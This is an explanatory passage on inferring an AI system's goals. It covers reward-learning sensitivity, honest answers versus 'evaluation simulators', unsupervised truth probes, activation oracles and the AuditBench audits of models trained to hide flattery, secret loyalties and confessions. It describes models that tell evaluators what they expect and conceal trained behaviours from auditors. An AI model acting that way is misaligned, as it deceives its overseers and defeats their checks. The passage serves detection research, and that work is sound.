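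They also prove that the demonstrators can jointly reveal what an optimal agent would do even when none is close to optimal, as long as their bounds rule out enough of the wrong rewards. They tested this in a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy fell 0.389 short of the best return under the learned reward, and with all 20 it fell 0.043 short. The shortfall for a standard maximum-entropy method barely shrank, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method tended to reward whatever the demonstrators did often, including their mistakes.

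A constant reward satisfies all the bounds, so it always remains in the set. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues select the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a baseline policy, such as acting at random or, for a language model, the model before fine-tuning. This relies on also knowing that the baseline is substantially worse than the demonstrators.

### Averaging, caution and asking

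Another option is to average the rewards in the set. A system that maximizes expected return while uncertain about the reward does this implicitly, because a policy's average return over several rewards equals its return under the average of those rewards.

If several rewards each make the observed policy optimal, so does their average, because the conditions for optimality are linear inequalities. But if the observer doesn't know whether the agent maximizes or minimizes its reward, the candidate rewards can include both R and −R, which average to zero. Suppose a guest either values tea at 1, coffee at −1 and water at 0, or has the opposite tastes. If both possibilities are equally likely, every drink has an average value of 0, so the average represents the guest as indifferent even though the guest has preferences in both cases.

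The same happens with any finite set that a symmetry group maps to itself, if we weight its members equally. For example, if we give a reward of 1 to one of the three cells in a row and average over all permutations of the cells, every cell gets a reward of 1/3, and the preference we were trying to learn is lost.

This need not lead to a bad drink order, since the host has no better information about tea and coffee. The bigger problem is that averaging hides the value of finding out which drink the guest prefers. If asking the guest reduces the reward by 0.2 and gets a reliable answer, the host can expect 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A host who keeps both hypotheses will ask, but one who replaces them with their average expects asking to reduce the reward by 0.2 and gain nothing.

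A cautious host might choose the option with the best worst case. Tea and coffee could each be worth −1, so the host serves water. This gives up any chance of the best outcome and leaves the host just as uncertain at the next visit. Asking is better when it takes little effort and the answer shows which drink the guest prefers. If the guest might also reverse their answers, asking what they want is no more informative than watching what they drink.

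Both averaging and worst-case choice need a common scale. The average of R and −3R is −R, so the hypothesis with larger numbers determines the result, even though an optimal agent behaves the same way under −3R as under −R. The learner has to choose a scale, as Kim and colleagues do, and the choice can change its decisions.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

All these methods assume a model of how rewards lead to choices. Skalse and Abate examine how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. Some errors are harmless, such as using the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational agent, which only rescales the inferred rewards. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will also infer the right optimal policies for any agent that has some chance of taking every action but takes the best ones most often. Under their definitions, assuming perfect optimality is not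 robust to any error.

Errors about the discount or the dynamics are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for the usual models, an arbitrarily small error in either can lead to a bad result. Suppose our agent's discount is 0.9, but we think it is 0.89. Rewards of 0 for left, 890.8 for right and −1,000 for leaving B then fit its behaviour perfectly, because they make right worth 890.8 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 0.8. With the true discount, right is worth −9.2, so an agent maximising the inferred reward would go left.

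As with the earlier theorem about new environments, this requires extreme rewards. If we knew that every reward was between -3 and 3, an error of 0.01 in the discount could change the value of going right by at most 0.03. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, but point out that we must be sure the remaining set includes the true reward.

They also show that small errors in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 goes right 50.5 per cent of the time if right is worth 0.02 more than left, and 49.5 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.02 less. Excluding rewards with small numbers does not solve this, because potential shaping can make the numbers large while leaving every policy almost equally good.

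Using a second discount also makes the result sensitive to errors in that discount. If we thought the agent's second discount was 0.5 but it was 0.6, the agent would prefer right by 0.2, and we would calculate c as (0.8 − 0.2)/0.4 = 1.5 instead of 2. If the two discounts are close together, the calculation is fragile even when we know both exactly. With 0.9 and 0.89, the chance of going right differs by only 0.4 percentage points, and we would need to observe roughly 180,000 choices at each discount to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. The two discounts would still pass the rank test as different enough, because the test is based on perfect knowledge of both policies.

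## Evidence from inside the model

Demonstrations, comparisons and test results all show what a system does. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation we can test, the remaining evidence is in how the system produces that behaviour.

### Reporting a belief or predicting a verdict

Suppose engineers trained the code-checking AI from the earlier example by marking its answers right or wrong. It may have learned to say whether it believes the code is correct, or to predict what the engineers will conclude. If the engineers were right about every program in training, both policies would have received perfect scores. The policies give different answers only when the code contains errors too subtle for the engineers to notice.

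Friedl and colleagues call an answer *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee relies on a linesman who is usually right but has made a mistake. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that its evaluator will consider most probable. Their theorem assumes that

- the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess
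- its guesses are correct under every training condition but wrong under some other condition
- the training method may output any agent that is optimal in training.

The method may then output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. This follows from Lemma 1, because the goals of matching the truth and matching the evaluator have the same optimal policies in training.

Fallible feedback is worse, because an honest answer loses reward in training whenever the agent can predict that the evaluator will make a mistake. Under some technical conditions, every agent that is optimal in training is then an evaluation simulator. Developers therefore have a reason to leave out questions that their evaluators may get wrong. Leaving them out makes an honest agent possible but doesn't guarantee one.

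The theorem covers training methods that depend only on behaviour. Its formal model treats an agent as a function from conditions to policies and leaves out the agent's internal workings. A method that also examined how a network computes its answers could reject one of two agents that behave identically in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which study a network's internal workings, as future work. Their theorem doesn't rule out that such feedback would succeed, but it gives no reason to expect it to.

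### Looking for truth without labels

A language model converts text into *activations*, long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. If the model represents whether a statement is true, some pattern in its activations should differ between true and false statements. Researchers can look for this pattern with a *probe*, a small classifier that takes activations as input. They usually train it on statements people have labelled true or false.

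Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without the labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

1. Write each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Call these x⁺ and x⁻.
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average over all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
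3. Train a probe p that gives each version a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that it is true.

The loss for each question is

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The total is 0 only if one version gets 1 and the other gets 0.

Exchanging p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) leaves the loss unchanged, because neither the sum nor the minimum depends on the order of the two numbers, but it reverses the probe's answer. The probe answers "yes" when the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. With p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 and the average is 0.85. After the exchange, the loss is still 0.05, but the average is 0.15.

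We can also exchange true and false by replacing p with 1 − p, but this preserves the loss only if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they do in any perfect solution. In the example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.02, because the second term rewards probabilities near 0 but not probabilities near 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, removed this asymmetry by including 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) in the minimum. The symmetry is then exact, and both versions of the example have a loss of 0.02.

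Burns and colleagues needed a way to decide which of the probe's two groups was the true one. In their evaluations, they scored the probe both ways against the correct answers and reported the higher accuracy, which uses labels, but only to choose between two options. They also described a way to avoid labels in principle. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. Whichever group the joint statement falls into is the false group. This assumes that the model doesn't also swap "and" and "or", as in the reversed reading of the truth tables.

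Determining the sign takes few labels. CCS was right about 71 per cent of the time, averaged over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67 per cent for the models' own answers and 84 per cent for a probe trained on labels. For a probe with 71 per cent accuracy, one labelled question gives the correct sign 71 per cent of the time, and a majority of eleven independent ones does so about 93 per cent of the time.

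### Everything else that fits

Truth is not the only feature that satisfies the loss. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the loss is

[h + (1 − h) − 1]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0.

With n questions there are 2ⁿ such rules, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that all of them are optimal. They also prove that we can turn any probe, even an imperfect one, into a probe that gives any chosen set of answers with the same corrected loss. To do this, we replace p with 1 − p on the questions whose answers we want to change. Each question therefore has its own sign, and labeling one gives us no information about the others. If the probe could be any function, we would need to label every question.

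Actual probes are much more limited. CCS uses a weighted sum of the activations, which may be unable to express most of these rules, and training may not find the ones it can express. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what such probes learn in practice.

In the first experiment, either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt containing a film review. CCS distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well without these words, but its accuracy fell to chance when they were added, and many of the 50 probes predicted the added word perfectly instead. In a second experiment, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice on whether the review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion.

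In a third experiment, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice deliberately giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers for companies, while the rest gave the right ones. The only difference between the probes was their random starting weights. Probes trained on labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the right answer, but nothing in the CCS loss selected for it.

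Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong description of what the probes found. The prompt gives Alice's verdict and then a proposed answer, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the two words match. Farquhar and colleagues note that their results fit both descriptions.

Adding more consistency conditions may not help. To predict what people write, a language model has to keep track of what different people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as its own. In the code example, the predictions that an engineer will call a program correct and that the engineer will call it incorrect are also opposites. Burns has suggested that there may be few enough truth-like features to list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text.

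### Coherence with what the model has read

A later method adds a different condition. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels that make each other predictable. Their method, internal coherence maximization, doesn't read activations, but asks a pretrained model how probable each label is, given all the other examples and their labels. The score for a set of labels is

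α × (sum of the log-probabilities) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two.

In one of their examples, four claims need labels:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Exactly one claim in each pair is true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The two sets that treat honesty and correct code alike score higher on predictability, but each reverses every label in the other. Because the model has learned what "harmless" means, it assigns a higher probability to honesty being the harmless option, and this decides between the two sets.

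Some consistency rules can also determine the sign. For mathematics problems, the rule was that two different answers can't both be true. If one of three answers is right, the labels are true, false, false. Reversing them gives false, true, true, which breaks the rule.

The method worked well on familiar concepts. Models trained on its labels were 90.9 per cent accurate at judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, compared with 92.0 per cent for models trained on the correct labels. When the search began with only wrong labels, accuracy fell only moderately. CCS did much worse on the same tasks, even when its sign was chosen to give the higher accuracy.

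But the method did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model has a concept of the sun, but nothing in the task connected mentioning the sun with being a better poem. A few labelled poems might have helped where more unlabelled ones would not.

The 2026 paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* treats the pretrained model as a prior. That prior comes from text in which people had already used words like "true" and "harmless", so the paper seems right to call the methods it describes semi-supervised when we consider the whole training process.

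The labels may therefore reflect what people would say rather than what is true, but one result counts against this. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, people identified the man's post 60 per cent of the time, while the method's labels led to about 80 per cent accuracy. A model that only predicted people's guesses would have done worse. However, the researchers could check this result because the bloggers' genders were on record, and they couldn't do the same for code errors that nobody can find.

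### Training a model to read activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, take the opposite approach and use a great many examples with known answers. An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. The researchers insert the activations at placeholders in the oracle's prompt, add a question, and train it to give the right answer. They used about a million examples of three kinds:

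- questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it should adopt
- yes-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- requests for the words that came before or after the recorded activations.

They then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one task, each of 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of tests, while the best earlier method based on internal evidence named it in 4 per cent. In another task, models followed hidden instructions written in code, and the oracle's accuracy was 59 per cent, against 52 per cent. The oracles had not been trained on activations from models with secrets, so what they learned from ordinary examples carried over to some extent. However, a method that used only prompts did better on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

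The oracles often guess wrong without expressing any doubt, and they don't show how they reached an answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may also reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, in which case its answer contains nothing that a reader of the text couldn't work out. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by teaching models facts about fictional people and then recording activations from a prompt that gave only a name. The oracles for three open-weight models got about 14 per cent of the facts right, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training, so they evidently extracted some information that wasn't in the text, though not much.

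The choice of training examples may also create blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots for particular concepts by comparing oracles that differ only in whether their training activations came from an ordinary model or one with a secret word.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can test such methods by giving a model a hidden behaviour and asking someone else to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced these *auditing games* in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger version with 56 models trained from Llama 3.3 70B. It covers 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Four models have each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

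The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

| Auditor's access | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a tool that steers the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
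| Chat, and a helper that writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that has the model continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

The most successful tools needed no access to the model's internals. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations, and they often made results worse when the training against confession was stronger. Activation oracles were among the best of the internal tools.

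These results don't show that internal evidence is useless when behaviour is identical. All 56 models showed their hidden behaviour more often than the original model in tests designed to bring it out, so the right prompts could expose it. The audits measured how well each tool helped the auditor find an existing difference in behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor didn't use, couldn't tell from noise, or failed to turn into a hypothesis.

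Models that learned from descriptions were the easiest to audit. Their training documents described the behaviour in words, which may have made it easier for the models to repeat those words or for an oracle to read them. An agent like the one in CoinRun learns its goal from rewards, and nobody describes that goal to it. In this respect it resembles the models that learned from examples, which were the ones internal tools helped least with.

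### Separating mechanisms and naming them

One trained version of the tiny network has weights of 0.6 for the coin and 0.4 for the wall, and the other has the reverse. We can't distinguish them by testing on images that contain both objects, but we can by reading their weights. We could also switch off the first input, the coin, in each network. The first network would then output 0.4 and the second 0.6, which separates the effects of the coin and the wall without an image in which the two are apart.

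But if we don't know which input is which, we only know that one network relies more on its first input. Calling that input "coin" or "wall" fits everything we have observed. A picture of a coin on a blank background would show which input responds to coins. The picture needs no level to play and no reward to earn, so it may be much easier to produce than a realistic test of the agent's goal.

For the code checker, testers could plant errors in programs and keep the programs whose errors the engineers miss. In these programs, the engineers' verdict differs from the truth, and the testers know both. The checker's activations on them could show which representation tracks the errors and which tracks the verdict. Applying this result to errors too subtle for anyone to plant assumes that the representations work the same way there. An honest checker and an evaluation simulator might each contain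 both representations, so the testers would also have to alter each representation and see which one changes the checker's answer.
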